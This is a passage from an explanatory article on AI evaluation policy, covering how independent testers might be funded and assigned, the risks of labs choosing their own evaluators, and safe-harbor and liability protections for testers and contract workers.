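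Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a fund would cost. Besides the tests, companies would have to pay for the administrator, the committee and the appeals. They would also have to open confidential systems to testers they hadn't chosen, which is a serious concern when a tester also works for their competitors. Small companies could pay for checks designed for large ones, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest fees on a sliding scale.

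The main alternative is for companies to keep choosing their evaluators voluntarily. Kalkar and colleagues compare this approach, which they say leading labs and the Trump administration have endorsed, to the way banks shopped for favorable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The voluntary approach can still produce useful work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. But Anthropic chose METR, and another lab could choose a less thorough evaluator.

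Assigning testers from a list would also give political power to whoever controls the list. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. An administration could leave such groups off the list if it disliked them, or give them most of the work if it favored them.

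Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives to company-paid audits by the end of 2026. In November, according to Kalkar and colleagues, many of the bodies needed for these alternatives, including a fund administrator, either did not exist or had no authority over AI testing. A cheaper first step would be to copy Britain's financial regulator, which can order a bank to undergo an independent review at the bank's expense and can appoint the reviewer itself. This requires no fund, and an AI regulator could reserve such reviews for tests it doubted.

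### Legal protection for testers

A tester may withhold a finding or turn down a risky job for fear of a lawsuit. For instance, a company whose share price fell after a critical report might sue the auditor. Researchers who test a public chatbot without permission also risk losing their accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors", rules that protect people who test in good faith, follow agreed procedures and disclose flaws responsibly. Labs could provide much of this protection immediately by promising not to sue these people or suspend their accounts.

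Too much protection from lawsuits would leave injured people with nobody to claim from, so Brundage and colleagues warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, could create a wide gap by protecting licensed testing organizations from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. A manager who deliberately hid the insulin finding might still be liable, but one who carelessly downgraded it to "medium" probably would not be.

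These protections are for organizations and researchers who fear the company whose system they test. A contract tester at a BPO firm has more reason to fear her own employer, so a safe harbor against the bank would not help her. She would need a rule against retaliation that covers vendors and staffing agencies.
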